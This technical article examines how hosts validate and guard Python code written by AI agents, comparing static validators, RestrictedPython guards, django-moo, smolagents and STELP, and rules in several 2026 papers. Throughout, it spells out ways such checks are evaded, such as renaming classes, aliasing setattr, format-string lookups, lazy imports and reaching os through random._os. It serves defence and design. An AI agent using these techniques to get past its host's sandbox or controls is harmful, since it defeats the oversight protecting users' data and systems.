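Helper.set(account)
```

The validator would see a class writing to its own object, but the call at the end passes the account as `self` and raises the account's limit. The exception would still be reasonable where the main concern is mistakes, because a model is unlikely to write this by accident. To stop an attacker, the host needs a guard that checks the actual object when the write happens.

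A validator that permits all attribute writes except those to host classes has a similar problem. It can search for writes that use the name `Account`, but a program can run `A = Account` and then `A.pay = other_function`, where the write doesn't contain that name. The developer has to choose between a broad rule that blocks some useful code and a narrow rule that a program can evade by giving the class another name.

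### Writes to items

The small validator permits `totals["March"] = 125` because programs can hardly work with dictionaries and lists otherwise. This rule also allows pandas assignments in bracket form. It is dangerous because many programs store important data in dictionaries. If the account kept its limit in a dictionary called `settings`, `account.settings["limit"] = 500` would pass.

A developer could reject item writes when the part before the brackets contains an attribute, and permit them on plain variables. This rule would reject the line above and accept the one about March, but it would miss `s = account.settings` followed by `s["limit"] = 500`. No rule on item writes would catch `account.settings.update(limit=500)`, because that is a method call. It's probably better to keep mutable dictionaries off the objects that the agent receives than to add more rules on item writes.

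### Functions that access attributes by name

Python has built-in functions that can access and change attributes without the dot. `getattr` reads an attribute, `setattr` writes one and `delattr` deletes one, and each takes the attribute's name as a string. `vars(account)` returns the account's own dictionary, so `vars(account)["limit"] = 500` also sets the limit to 500. None of these produces an attribute node with the context `Store`, so without a rule on these functions, code could easily get around the rule on attribute writes.

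The rule should cover every mention of `setattr`, not just calls to it, because a program can run `f = setattr` and then call `f(account, "limit", 500)`. Invariant Labs' *Code Validation*, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' messages and actions, includes an example rule that tests whether "eval" is among the names of the functions a program calls. Going by that description, the example rule would miss `f = eval` followed by `f(text)`. The tool also lists the built-in functions a program uses, which may be a better basis for the `setattr` rule. None of its documented result fields covers attribute writes, so a developer would need the tool's other component, the pattern-based analyser Semgrep, to catch `account.limit = 500`.

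Rejecting `getattr` blocks some ordinary code, such as `getattr(item, "price", 0)`, which reads a price that may be missing. A validator could accept `getattr` when the program calls it directly with a constant string as the second argument, and then apply the usual attribute rules to that string. It would still have to reject calls where the program computes the string, because the tree doesn't show what the result will be.

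Some standard library modules can also read attributes by name, as `getattr` does. For example, `operator.attrgetter("limit")` creates a function that reads the `limit` attribute of any object passed to it. How well a ban on `getattr` works therefore depends on which modules the agent can import.

### When Python adds syntax

The small validator mostly uses allowlists, which permit only what they list, whereas a denylist forbids only what it lists. A developer can make either work for the same set of test programs on today's Python, but they behave very differently after a Python upgrade.

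Python 3.10 introduced the `match` statement. A denylist written before that version, with a rule against dunder names in attribute nodes, would accept `case Account(__class__=c)` as soon as the host upgraded. An allowlist of node types would reject the program because it had no entry for `Match`. It would also reject the template strings that Python 3.14 introduced until someone reviewed them and added their nodes.

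RestrictedPython follows the allowlist approach and denies every node type for which its developers haven't written a method. Python 3.15 showed where that approach falls short. Python documentation's *What’s new in Python 3.15* gives 9 October 2026 as the release date and describes, among other things, lazy imports, which load a module only when the program first uses it. RestrictedPython's *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15* includes a security audit of the new version, and the results were mixed:

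| Change in Python 3.15 | How the parser represents it | Effect on RestrictedPython |
|---|---|---|
| `lazy import json` | The existing import node, with a new field `is_lazy` | Got past the allowlist; the developers added an explicit ban |
| `[*x for x in seq]` and similar unpacking | Existing nodes in a new combination | Got past the allowlist; the developers added an explicit ban |
| Unary plus in `match` patterns | Part of a `match` statement | None, because `match` was already forbidden |
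| New built-ins `frozendict` and `sentinel` | Ordinary names | None, because the list of built-ins is an allowlist |

Lazy imports were a hole in this library because they bypass its guarded version of `__import__`, the function that Python normally calls for an import statement. A lazy import calls `__lazy_import__` instead. The unpacking syntax bypassed another guard, which checks what a program loops over. The small validator above has neither problem, because it checks the module's name in the tree and has no guards to bypass. It would accept `lazy import math` and reject `lazy import os`.

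So an allowlist of node types protects against new nodes, but not against new meanings for old ones. A developer can detect some of these changes by recording the grammar as well. Since Python 3.13, each node class has had a `_field_types` dictionary that gives the type of every field. A test that compared these dictionaries with a saved copy would detect `is_lazy`. It would also detect that the value in a dictionary comprehension is now optional, a change that lets the parser represent `{**x for x in seq}` by omitting the value. But it would miss `[*x for x in seq]`, because the grammar already permitted any expression in that position.

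The same audit is a good argument against denylists. RestrictedPython keeps a list of forbidden attributes that expose a program's internals, such as the frames of generators. While reviewing the list for Python 3.15, the developers found and added three missing attributes of asynchronous generators. These attributes had already been in Python since version 3.6, released in 2016.

An upgrade can also disable a rule by removing a feature the rule depends on. Older versions of Python called a `visit_Str` method for every string in the tree. Python 3.14 no longer does, so developers have to use `visit_Constant` instead. If a validator checks for suspicious strings in `visit_Str`, that check stops running after the upgrade, and Python raises no error.

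For these reasons, the host should refuse to start on a version of Python that nobody has reviewed. `ast.parse()` can parse with an older version's grammar, but the documentation calls this a best effort and doesn't guarantee the same result, so it can't replace a review. The drawback of refusing is that the agent may write valid new syntax and have it rejected until the review is done.

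## What do validators published since 2025 forbid?

The small validator from the previous section rejects every write to an attribute. Of four rule sets published in 2026, only one has a rule like this. Going by their stated rules, the other three would accept `account.limit = 500`, and one of them requires the model to define a class. These choices make more sense once you know what each system uses the code for.

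### Four systems and their code

*From Language Models to Control Policies* is about steel mills, which roll a heated slab thinner over several passes. A model, nearly always Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a Python function that receives measurements of the slab and returns the settings for the next pass. The function needs little besides arithmetic.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DrugClaw, a system that answers questions about medicines from sources such as drug labels and reports of side effects. For each part of a question, GPT-5-mini writes a short program that searches one source through a host-owned Python object, which the paper calls a skill.

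In *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a model writes small functions that each compute one property of a DNA or RNA sequence, such as the share of the bases G and C. Other software then tests which properties predict a biological outcome. The paper notes that a malicious data file could lead the model to write harmful code, because the prompts contain rows of the user's data.

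In *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writes harnesses, the code around a language model that builds prompts, calls the model and reads its answers. Each harness receives a client, the object through which it contacts the model.

### Writes to attributes

The steel study's 29 static checks fall into eight categories, and most concern steel or general reliability, such as checks for unguarded divisions and settings outside the permitted range. Only six are security checks, which cover imports, `exec` and `eval`, file access and dunder names, among other things. One of these requires the target of every attribute assignment to be on an allowlist. The paper doesn't print the list or specify whether it contains variables or fields, so renaming an object may be enough to bypass the check.

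Banning writes like `heuristic.prev_hr = val`, the example from the first section, probably does more for predictability than for the host's security. A function that remembers earlier calls can return different settings for the same slab, and the paper aims for deterministic functions that can be verified. But memory has legitimate uses. In the run that produced the best controller, one function kept the state of a PID controller, a common design that uses past errors, in a global variable. A separate check on global state flagged this, but a rule on attributes alone would have missed it.

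It is unclear how often models write such code. None of the 18 functions from that run stored a value on the function object or used a dunder attribute. Both occurred in other runs among the 52, but the paper doesn't say how often. Its later audit of 174 functions can't provide a count either, because it covers only that run and a separate series of 15 searches.

None of the other three papers states a rule on ordinary attribute assignment. For SeqMaestro's main input this hardly matters, because a sequence is text and Python text can't change. Imported modules are more exposed. DrugClaw permits the `statistics` module, partly so that programs can take the median of repeated measurements of a drug's potency. Its stated rules would also accept this program:

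```python
import statistics
statistics.median = min
```

Unless the runtime gives each program its own copy of the module, every later call to `statistics.median` in the process would return the lowest measurement. Python would raise no error, and each result would look plausible.

MoMHa's stated rules treat attribute assignment inconsistently. They ban calls to `setattr` and `delattr` but don't cover assignment with a dot, so the guard would reject `setattr(account, "limit", 500)` and accept `account.limit = 500`. This may well be intentional, since a harness would normally store its client with `self.client = client`. Banning `setattr` still has some value, because a program can compute the field name it passes to `setattr`, which makes the write harder to review.

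### Class definitions

The steel study flags class definitions, while DrugClaw rejects them. DrugClaw's denylist has nine node types: `ClassDef`, `While`, `With`, `AsyncWith`, `AsyncFor`, `AsyncFunctionDef`, `Global`, `Nonlocal` and `Lambda`. Wang and colleagues want to exclude loops with no fixed end, hidden effects through shared variables, and function definitions that complicate the analysis.

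The list blocks some common code, such as `sorted(records, key=lambda r: r["dose"])`. It still allows code that runs for a very long time, such as a `for` loop over `range(10**12)`, which contains none of the nine nodes. DrugClaw relies on a timeout to stop such code. Like any denylist, the list needs a review after each Python upgrade.

SeqMaestro instead restricts where code may appear, allowing only imports and function definitions at the top level of a file. Loading the file therefore runs almost none of the model's code. But Python evaluates default arguments when it runs a definition, so `def f(seq, n=g()):` calls `g` during loading. Decorators, which are functions that modify another function as Python defines it, also run at that point. The rule also rejects harmless constants such as `BASES = "ACGT"`.

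SeqMaestro's placement rule would permit a class inside a function, because that class isn't at the top level. However, Python needs the built-in `__build_class__` to run a class statement. SeqMaestro supplies only a minimal set of built-ins, and Saveliev and colleagues don't say whether it includes `__build_class__`.

Unlike DrugClaw, MoMHa requires every harness to define a class named `Harness` with the methods `__init__` and `run`, so a ban on class definitions or on all dunder names would reject every candidate.

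The published rules barely address changes to an existing class. No stated rule in DrugClaw, SeqMaestro or MoMHa would reject `Account.pay = other_function`. The steel study's rule on assignment targets would flag it unless `Account` or `pay` was on the allowlist.

### Dunder names

SeqMaestro refuses any attribute name that begins with a double underscore, and the steel study's audit flags access to double-underscore names. DrugClaw puts a proxy in front of the skill. The proxy is an object that receives the program's requests and passes on the permitted ones, and it refuses `__class__`, `__globals__`, `__subclasses__` and similar names.

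The proxy acts at runtime, so it can refuse some reads that don't appear as attributes in the syntax tree, such as those made through `format`. But it protects only the skill. The paper describes no rule against dunder names in the source. Without one, an attacker could start from `(40).__class__`, which never goes through the proxy. The released code may contain a check that the paper omits.

MoMHa bans eight attribute names: `system`, `popen`, `Popen`, `check_output`, `listdir`, `rmtree`, `communicate` and `urlopen`. None of them is a double-underscore name. Most are used to start programs, deal with files or open web addresses. The list therefore targets the last step of an escape but doesn't block the path through classes and base classes.

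Banning such plain names can also block harmless code. For example, a harness might store the "system prompt", which gives a language model its general instructions, with `self.system = "Answer briefly."`. If the guard checks all attributes for banned names, and not just calls, it will reject that line.

### Imports and lookups by name

DrugClaw has the clearest import rule. Programs can import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. They can use only 24 built-ins, including `len`, `sum`, `sorted` and four types of exception. Neither `getattr` nor `setattr` is among them, so programs can't use either one. The paper also names 11 built-ins that it blocks explicitly, but that list leaves out both functions, so it would not have blocked them on its own.

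SeqMaestro also limits imports to a short list, which the paper doesn't include. It rejects any reference to `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`, not just calls. `setattr` isn't among the rejected names, so it is available only if the minimal set of built-ins includes it. SeqMaestro compiles the same tree it inspected instead of parsing the text again.

MoMHa's published list of forbidden modules has 16 names, including `os`, `subprocess`, `socket` and `pathlib`, and ends with "and others". A reader therefore can't tell whether it covers `sqlite3`, which can create database files, or `multiprocessing`, which can start processes.

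### Rules that change with the task

MoMHa is the only one of the four whose rules vary by type of task, and it has three levels:

- Strict, for coding and database queries, has a tight allowlist of imports and fixed output formats.
- Light, for tasks such as classification and multiple-choice questions, keeps the standard banned imports but permits a wide range of others.
- Minimal, for mathematics, permits `eval` and `compile` so that a harness can evaluate expressions. The other banned calls stay banned.

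Adjusting the rules to the task makes sense in principle, since a harness that labels text doesn't need to open a database. But the exception for mathematics weakens far more than the ban on two functions, because the guard inspects only the program that calls `eval`. If the program builds the text for `eval` while it runs, that text can include `open` or `setattr`, and the guard won't detect them. A small parser for arithmetic would serve the same purpose without this problem.

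The table below compares the stated rules. "Not stated" means that the paper's description of its checks includes no such rule, though the code may contain one.

| Source | Attribute assignment | Class definition or mutation | Dunder names | Imports | Dynamic lookup | Further isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Language Models to Control Policies* | Target must be on an allowlist | Definitions flagged; mutation only through the rule on targets | Flagged | Flagged; environment offers `numpy` and `math` | `exec` and `eval` flagged; `getattr` and `setattr` not stated | A sandbox limited to two modules; OS-level isolation not stated |
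| Wang and colleagues, DrugClaw | Not stated | Definitions rejected; mutation not stated | Proxy refuses them on the skill; rule for other objects not stated | Four modules | `eval`, `exec` and `vars` blocked; `getattr` and `setattr` not among the permitted built-ins | Timeout; OS-level isolation not stated |
| Saveliev and colleagues, SeqMaestro | Not stated | No definitions at the top level; definitions inside functions and mutation not stated | Attribute names with two leading underscores refused | A short allowlist, contents not stated | `getattr`, `eval`, `exec` and `compile` refused; `setattr` not stated | Process isolation not attempted |
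| Mukherjee and Tanjim, MoMHa | Not stated for plain assignment | A `Harness` class required; mutation not stated | `__import__` calls banned and `__init__` required; no general rule stated | Denylist of 16 named modules and others; allowlists vary by task | `getattr`, `setattr` and `delattr` banned; `eval` and `compile` permitted for mathematics | Limits on time, tokens and calls; nearly empty environment; starts in `/tmp` |

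### What happens after a rejection

DrugClaw's host calls the skill's standard `retrieve` method with the original question if validation fails, the proxy refuses an access, or the program times out. Unlike SpatialClaw, the spatial-reasoning system from the first section, DrugClaw doesn't ask the model to try again. The user still gets data, though possibly without the filters the program would have applied. The system logs the failure but doesn't show it to the user.

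This fallback has a security advantage that Wang and colleagues don't mention. A model that tries to get around a rule, or that follows injected instructions, gets no error message to learn from and no second try. But the fallback works only because every skill already has a safe default. An agent paying a bill or drawing a chart usually has no such default.

SeqMaestro discards a rejected function and counts it. If a prompt starts to produce unusable code, the operator will notice the number of candidates shrinking. MoMHa logs the rejection and requests the next proposal. Both systems generate many candidates, so losing one has little effect.

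The steel study's audit runs 29 checks and reports warnings and errors. It ran after the search, so the simulator had already executed the functions. The study suggests using the audit as a filter during the search in future, which would be practical because it takes a median of 0.05 seconds per function.

### A false warning on the best controller

That change would need some care, because one of the security checks produces false warnings. It compares the names in a function with a list of allowed names, but it doesn't recognise those that come from helper functions inside the controller. A simplified example looks like this:

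```python
def heuristic(info, action_mask):
    def limit_to(x, low, high):
        return max(low, min(x, high))
    wait = limit_to(info["temperature"] / 100, 1, 120)
    ...
```

`limit_to` is harmless. The best controller of all 52 runs came from iteration 8 of a run in which the model wrote helpers like this from iteration 7 on, and the check warned about each of them. If the check had rejected programs instead of warning about them, it would have discarded that controller.

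The flaw should be easy to fix, since a validator can collect the names a program defines before it looks for unknown ones. The small validator from the previous section avoids the problem by comparing only the names of Python's built-ins with its list.

False warnings also make the number of warnings a poor guide to quality. Across the 174 audited functions, those with more warnings performed slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.16), because better functions tend to be longer, and longer functions trigger more checks.

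Running the audit on all 174 functions also revealed five defects in its other parts, which were then fixed. Two of them gave the functions test inputs that didn't match the simulator, which made 22 functions appear to break a rule. Another affected a tool that tries to prove properties for all valid inputs. The tool kept old values for variables after lines it couldn't translate, so it "proved" that a thicker slab always leads to a larger reduction for 63 functions, including the best controller, which violates that property. None of these defects was in the 29 static checks, but they are a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a clean report from a new checker.

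### What the published figures measure

Only DrugClaw reports a rejection rate for its validator. The validator rejected fewer than 1% of the programs in the reported runs, and fewer than 0.5% of skill calls timed out. This suggests that the rules rarely interfere with the work. The rejection rate isn't evidence about security, because a program such as `statistics.median = min` would count as accepted. The paper also doesn't say what the rejected programs contained, so readers can't tell whether the validator stopped harmful code or only harmless uses of features such as `lambda`.

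None of the 174 functions in the steel study had an error-level finding, only warnings. The most frequent warnings were unrelated to security. For example, 45% of the functions contained an unguarded division.

In MoMHa, about 30% of roughly 100 proposals per task type reached the final acceptance step. To get there, they had to pass four gates: the syntax check, a trial run with a simulated model, a small evaluation and a minimum score. The paper gives no separate pass rate for the syntax check.

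MoMHa also scores a perfect 1.00 for "code-structural" safety on all 17 task types. Mukherjee and Tanjim state that this score is guaranteed because the guard has already removed the candidates that would fail. The comparison system, which searches for harnesses without the guard, averaged 0.62 on the seven task types where it wrote its own code. Two of its seven scores were zero because none of its candidates for those tasks was valid Python, and it lost points elsewhere partly for omitting the `Harness` class. The gap between 0.62 and 1.00 therefore mostly reflects malformed code. The paper's headline safety score of 0.781 instead measures whether the finished system refuses unsafe requests from users and still helps with harmless ones.

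SeqMaestro counts the functions it rejects, but the description of its checks doesn't give a rejection rate. None of the four descriptions reports a test in which someone tried to get hostile code past the validator, so the case for using these rule sets to stop attackers rests only on their design.

### What else protects the host

Saveliev and colleagues are the most candid about the limits of such checks. They write that their measures make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that only isolating the process would stop a patient adversary, and they haven't attempted to isolate it.

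DrugClaw's timeout uses an operating system alarm signal, which is enough for most slow programs. However, Python runs its own signal handlers only between bytecode instructions. If DrugClaw handles the alarm in Python, a single long call such as `sum(range(10**12))` could delay the timeout, and DrugClaw permits both `sum` and `range`.

MoMHa has the most extensive limits of the four. A harness gets 30 seconds per call and 300 seconds in total, with caps of 100,000 tokens and 200 model calls. It starts in `/tmp`, and its environment variables contain only the search path for programs. This keeps out passwords that developers often store in environment variables, although the client object may contain a key of its own. Starting in `/tmp` doesn't restrict file access, because a program can still open a file elsewhere by its full path. According to the paper, the guard and the sandbox together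 prevent file and network operations. Judging by the measures it lists, the guard has to provide most of that protection, and it permits `eval` in mathematics tasks.

SeqMaestro and MoMHa both also give a model access that these checks don't cover. The agent that ran SeqMaestro for the reported results used GPT-5.6 Sol and could run shell commands. Its instructions limited it to creating files in one folder, but it could write its own code to prepare the data. The three checks apply to the feature functions, and the paper doesn't say that the agent's other code goes through them. Claude Code reads files and writes new ones while it designs harnesses for MoMHa, and the guard inspects only the finished harness. An attacker who could influence either agent might not need to get past the validator.

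## How can checks continue while the program runs?

Several gaps in static rules arise because a name in the source doesn't show which object it refers to. A guard avoids this problem because it runs after Python has resolved the name to an object. For example, after `chart = account`, a guard that checks a write to `chart.limit` receives the account object itself.

A guard can also distinguish assignments that look alike in the syntax tree. It receives an instance for `account.pay = f`, a class for `Account.pay = f`, and a module for `statistics.median = min`. Even if a program computes an attribute name, as in `getattr(account, "__cl" + "ass__")`, a guarded `getattr` receives the complete string `__class__`.

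Standard Python doesn't normally call the host's guard before changing an attribute, so the host has to arrange for the guard to run. A proxy like DrugClaw's does this for one object. To cover every object, the host can rewrite the agent's program so that each attribute access calls a guard, or run the program in a special interpreter.

### How RestrictedPython rewrites a read and a write

RestrictedPython rewrites the program. Its function `compile_restricted` replaces Python's own `compile`. Suppose the agent writes this line:

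```python
account.balance = account.balance - charges[0]
```

After rewriting, it looks roughly like this:

```python
_write_(account).balance = _getattr_(account, "balance") - _getitem_(charges, 0)
```

The host puts `_write_`, `_getattr_` and `_getitem_` among the program's global variables. The read of `account.balance` takes four steps:

1. The compiler finds an attribute node with the context `Load` and checks the name. A name like `_limit` or `__class__` causes an error, and nothing runs.
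2. The compiler replaces the node with a call to `_getattr_`, with the object and the name `"balance"` as arguments.
3. When the program reaches this line, Python looks up `account` and passes the object to `_getattr_`.
4. `_getattr_` returns the value, here 2000, or raises an exception.

For the write, the compiler checks the name in the same way but wraps only the object in a call to `_write_`, which receives the account but not the field's name or the new value. According to RestrictedPython's documentation, `_write_` should return the object if the program may change it, and otherwise raise an exception. Python then makes the assignment on whatever `_write_` returned. Forgetting to supply `_write_` is a safe mistake for the host to make, because the name is then undefined and every attribute write fails.

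The rewriting applies only to the agent's code. The host's class `Account` goes through the normal compiler, so `pay` can still write to `balance`, but the agent's code can't. Frozen dataclasses and `__slots__` can't restrict the agent's code without also restricting the host's.

The guards are ordinary global variables, so they still depend on the compiler's static rule against variable names that begin with an underscore. RestrictedPython closed a gap in this rule, involving one kind of function parameter, as recently as June 2026.

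### A write guard for the account

The developer of the payment host could supply this guard:

```python
def write_guard(obj):
    if type(obj) in (Chart, dict, list) or type(obj).__module__ == "agent":
        return obj
    raise TypeError(f"cannot change an object of type {type(obj).__name__}")
```

The host passes it to the program as `_write_`. It also sets the program's `__name__` to `"agent"`, which Python records on every class that the program defines. The guard then gives these results:

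| Line in the agent's program | Type that the guard receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `chart.title = "March bills"` | `Chart` | Succeeds |
| `totals["March"] = 125` | `dict` | Succeeds |
| `chart = account`, then `chart.limit = 500` | `Account` | Error at the second assignment |
| `Account.pay = other_function` | `type`, the type of classes | Error |
| `self.name = name`, in the constructor of an agent-defined `Bill` | `Bill` | Succeeds |
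| `self.limit = 500`, when the program calls `Helper.set(account)` | `Account` | Error |

The small validator from earlier rejects the chart title and all class definitions. This guard permits both and still protects the account from direct writes.

The runtime guard needs help from the compiler's name rule in one case. RestrictedPython lets programs define eight special methods, including `__init__` and `__eq__`, but the rule stops programs from calling these methods by name. Otherwise, `account.__init__(2000, 500)` would reset the limit, because the host's own constructor would write the value without running the guard.

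### The ready-made guards

RestrictedPython also supplies a write guard called `full_write_guard`. It returns dictionaries and lists unchanged, so the program can modify them, and it generally puts any other object in a wrapper. An old copy of the code in a repository of Trinity Desktop shows how the wrapper works. When Python assigns to `limit` on the wrapper, the wrapper looks for a method called `__guarded_setattr__` on the real object. If the method exists, the wrapper passes it the field's name and the new value. If not, the assignment fails. The developer could therefore let the agent write a note on an account but not change its limit:

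```python
    def __guarded_setattr__(self, name, value):
        if name != "note":
            raise TypeError(f"cannot change {name}")
        self.note = value
```

The documentation for RestrictedPython 8.0 shows the guard applied to a bike shed object. The program can read the shed's colour, but trying to change it raises `TypeError: attribute-less object (assign or del)`. This message would probably confuse a model, since the shed does have attributes. An agent developer should replace it with one that states the rule.

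Because of the exception for dictionaries, the earlier example `account.settings["limit"] = 500` would still succeed.

`full_write_guard` is too strict for data analysis. A code change by Fontaine in a repository of the software company Nexedi adds NumPy arrays and pandas tables to the types that programs may modify. It does this by altering a variable inside the guard function while the host runs, which is the kind of change that hosts try to prevent agents from making. The change also lets programs write to every table the agent can reach, including any that other parts of the host rely on.

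For reads, the library supplies `safer_getattr`, which blocks underscore names and the string method `format`. If an attribute doesn't exist, it returns `None`, or another default the caller specifies, instead of raising an error. If a model misspells `account.limit` as `account.limitt`, the program continues with `None` and may fail much later, or not at all. Version 7.4 added `safer_getattr_raise`, which raises an error immediately when an attribute is missing. This is probably better for an agent, which needs the error message to correct its code.

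The third part of the protection is the set of built-in functions. RestrictedPython offers `safe_builtins` for general use, `limited_builtins` with restricted versions of `range`, `list` and `tuple`, and `utility_builtins` with modules such as `math`, `random` and `string`. A program that calls `open` under `safe_builtins` stops with an error because the name is undefined. Imports also fail at run time. The compiler accepts `import os`, and the program runs until it reaches that line.

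### What RestrictedPython leaves to the developer

In the documentation, RestrictedPython's maintainers call the library "only the raw material for restricted execution" and leave the policy to the developer. They also warn that compiling a program with the library's function isn't enough to sandbox it, because all calls to libraries remain available until the developer restricts the program's global variables. In the package description from June 2026, they state that RestrictedPython "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", but that it helps developers define a trusted environment and run untrusted code in it.

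The library makes the compiler call guards, but whether the environment can be trusted depends on those guards, the built-ins and every object the host adds.

The documentation's printing example uses Python's normal `getattr` as the read guard. The compiler still rejects underscore names there, but this guard doesn't block `format`, so anyone who copies the example loses that protection. The bike shed example is no longer in the documentation, possibly because version 8.2, released in May 2026, removed text that seemed to promote unsupported direct use of the guards. The documentation still has a to-do note to describe `full_write_guard` in more detail.

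### Why dotted reads and `getattr` need the same rules

django-moo shows how much work a complete policy takes. It is a server for text-based virtual worlds, built on the web framework Django, where users write small programs called verbs. The authors are people and not models, but their code runs in the same process as the server's live objects, as an agent's code often does. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* describes the guards that it adds to RestrictedPython.

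RestrictedPython rewrites `obj.__class__` but not `getattr(obj, "__class__")`, because the latter is an ordinary function call with a string as its argument. If the host supplied Python's normal `getattr`, a program could use it to avoid every rule on dotted reads. django-moo therefore installs one guard as `_getattr_` and another in place of `getattr`, and both apply the same rules. Its `hasattr`, which tests whether an attribute exists, returns `False` for every name that starts with an underscore.

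A host that supplies its own `_write_` should also supply a matching `setattr`, because RestrictedPython's ready-made replacement for `setattr` relies on `full_write_guard`. Otherwise `chart.title = "March bills"` might work while `setattr(chart, "title", "March bills")` fails. With a less strict replacement, `setattr` might instead allow a write that is blocked in ordinary attribute assignment.

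The string method `format` needs a rule too, because it looks up attributes with the interpreter's own internal function, which no guard in the program's variables can replace. A program can assemble the format string while it runs, as in `('{0.' + '__class__' + '}').format(obj)`, and django-moo found that this made searching the source useless. Its guards refuse the methods `format` and `format_map` on any string. django-moo also removed the standard `string` module from the permitted imports, because a class in that module calls the real `getattr`. RestrictedPython's `utility_builtins` includes `string`, so a developer can't assume that a ready-made collection suits every host.

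### Guards that use more than the name

With access to the real objects, django-moo's guards can apply rules that no validator could:

- The write guard checks whether the user running the verb has permission to change that particular object.
- When a dotted read on one module returns another module, the inner one must also be on a list of permitted modules. This blocks paths like `report.os`.
- On database query objects, programs can use only the methods on an allowlist. Methods such as `update()` and `delete()` write to the database directly and would skip the permission checks on individual objects. Methods that future versions of Django add stay blocked until someone permits them.

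However, a guard checks only the accesses that the program makes itself, so it misses changes that a permitted method makes internally. django-moo documents one such gap. Its guards refuse dictionary keys that start with an underscore, but `dict.update({'__class__': x})` inserts one without calling them. The maintainers see no obvious way to exploit this on its own, and they have left it open because closing it could break legitimate programs that pass dictionaries to library functions.

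Lists have the same problem. The server keeps a list of the users on whose behalf code is running. If a program could get the actual list, it could call `append` to add an administrator and later gain that person's permissions. django-moo gives the program a copy, so its changes don't affect the server's list.

The server also protects some objects through their own code. A shared object called `context` records who is running the current verb. The maintainers describe an unsafe design in which its fields aren't data descriptors, so one user's verb could override them and falsify the caller for every later task in the same process. django-moo therefore uses data descriptors, which raise an error on any write.

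Finally, the methods that save and delete game objects check permissions again, in case a program has reached an object by an unguarded route. This is probably the most useful idea in the design, since it still works after someone finds a way around the guards. The equivalent for the account would be a limit that the payment service enforces itself.

### An interpreter that works through the tree

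The `LocalPythonExecutor` in Hugging Face's smolagents parses the agent's code and executes the syntax tree itself, one operation at a time, instead of rewriting the program. To run `account.pay(40)`, an interpreter of this kind looks up `account`, fetches the attribute `pay`, evaluates the argument and makes the call, and it can check the result after each step. The program stops with an error if it reaches any type of operation the developers haven't implemented, so new Python syntax doesn't work until they add it.

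The interpreter lets programs import only authorised modules. A sample error in Hugging Face's documentation for version 1.13.0 lists 12 of them: `numpy`, which the example adds, and 11 from the standard library, including `math`, `random` and `statistics`. The interpreter also caps the number of operations, and it stops an endless `while` loop after one million iterations. Hugging Face's newer documentation, *Python code executors*, also lists a default time limit of 30 seconds.

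An import list alone can't stop code from reaching one module through another. `random` looks harmless, but `random._os` is Python's module for working with the operating system. Hugging Face's undated announcement *New smolagents update* describes an interpreter that addresses this by inspecting every value an operation returns. It permits plain types such as numbers, text and lists, and blocks dangerous modules and functions. For `random._os.system("echo hello")`, the interpreter fetches `_os`, identifies it as the module `os` and stops before it gets to `system`. It would also block `os` under any other name.

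This check is well suited to preventing escapes but does little to protect the account. The published rules don't mention attribute assignment, so `account.limit = 500` would presumably succeed, since the program legitimately has both the account and the number 500. `statistics.median = min` would presumably succeed too, because the agent's code works with real Python modules.

The interpreter also cannot check what happens inside a library. It runs the agent's own lines, but when they call a function from an installed package, standard Python runs that function with the host's permissions. Hugging Face gives the example of a program that uses the image library Pillow to fill the disk with 10,000 pictures. (As printed, the example would overwrite a single file 10,000 times because the file name string lacks the `f` prefix that would insert the number, but the point still holds.) The loop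 is far below the limit of one million iterations, and saving a picture is a normal use of Pillow.

### How Hugging Face's description changed

Hugging Face has always qualified its claims about this interpreter, though more on some pages than on others. An undated version of its tutorial, apparently the oldest, describes the interpreter as "designed for security" but "not watertight", and recommends a remote service to users who want to be extra cautious.

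By version 1.13.0, the tutorial called the interpreter "a first layer of security" and said that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. The announcement of the checks on returned values warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe".

In the technical reference for version 1.25.0, Hugging Face was more positive about the interpreter, still writing that the restrictions on imports and built-in functions made it "suitable for running untrusted code". A developer who read only that page would have been misled. In the 2026 text for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face replaced the phrase with "It is not a security sandbox" and directed users with untrusted code to a remote executor.

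The interpreter's documented settings are the same in both versions, so the new wording seems to correct the claim rather than reflect a change in the software. Anyone who chose smolagents because of the old wording should reconsider how they run it.

### STELP's checks and its test

*STELP*, from researchers at the bank Capital One, combines a static check with controlled execution. It parses the program into a syntax tree, and a validator checks the tree against a configuration that lists the permitted syntax, functions and modules. If the program passes, each node is converted into a call to STELP's own code for that node type, such as `execute_Call` for function calls, and STELP runs the result statement by statement. This code enforces limits on time, loops and nested calls. Calls to external tools go through a separate proxy service, with a time limit and automatic retries.

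Some checks happen only when the program reaches the relevant line. In one example from the STELP paper, a program searches Wikipedia, adds a record to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the last line, but the harmless-looking lines above it have already run. If the model corrects the program and runs it again from the start, it may add the record twice.

To test safety, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with solutions. They had Llama 3.3 70B insert 12 kinds of faults into the solutions, such as endless loops, calls to `eval` and attempts to open files, and people removed the unsuitable results. This left 470 unsafe programs and the 164 original ones. *STELP* blocked all the unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the safe ones. Meta's CodeShield, which searches code for known patterns without running it, blocked 68% of the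 unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

The reasons for the 470 blocks say more than the perfect score:

| Why STELP stopped the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| A function that wasn't on the list | 311 |
| A `while True` loop | 70 |
| A limit on time, nested calls or nested loops | 32 |
| An ordinary error: missing key, wrong type, overflow or division by zero | 30 |
| An import that wasn't on the list | 22 |
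| Syntax that wasn't on the list | 5 |

About two thirds of the unsafe programs called a function that the configuration didn't permit. The researchers had built this configuration by hand from the minimum permissions that the safe programs needed, then adjusted it slightly, so almost anything that a fault added was likely to be not permitted. The 98.1% has the same problem, because it comes from the programs that the researchers used to choose the permissions. A new task would probably need functions that the configuration doesn't include. It's also unclear whether the 30 ordinary errors should count as blocks, since some of those programs may have crashed even without STELP.

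No one wrote the faults specifically to get past STELP, and none of the 12 kinds involves tampering with a live object. The test configuration permits assignments and attributes but has no rule on combining them, so it would not clearly reject `account.limit = 500`. The result is good evidence that a narrow allowlist stops obviously harmful code, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows the rules.

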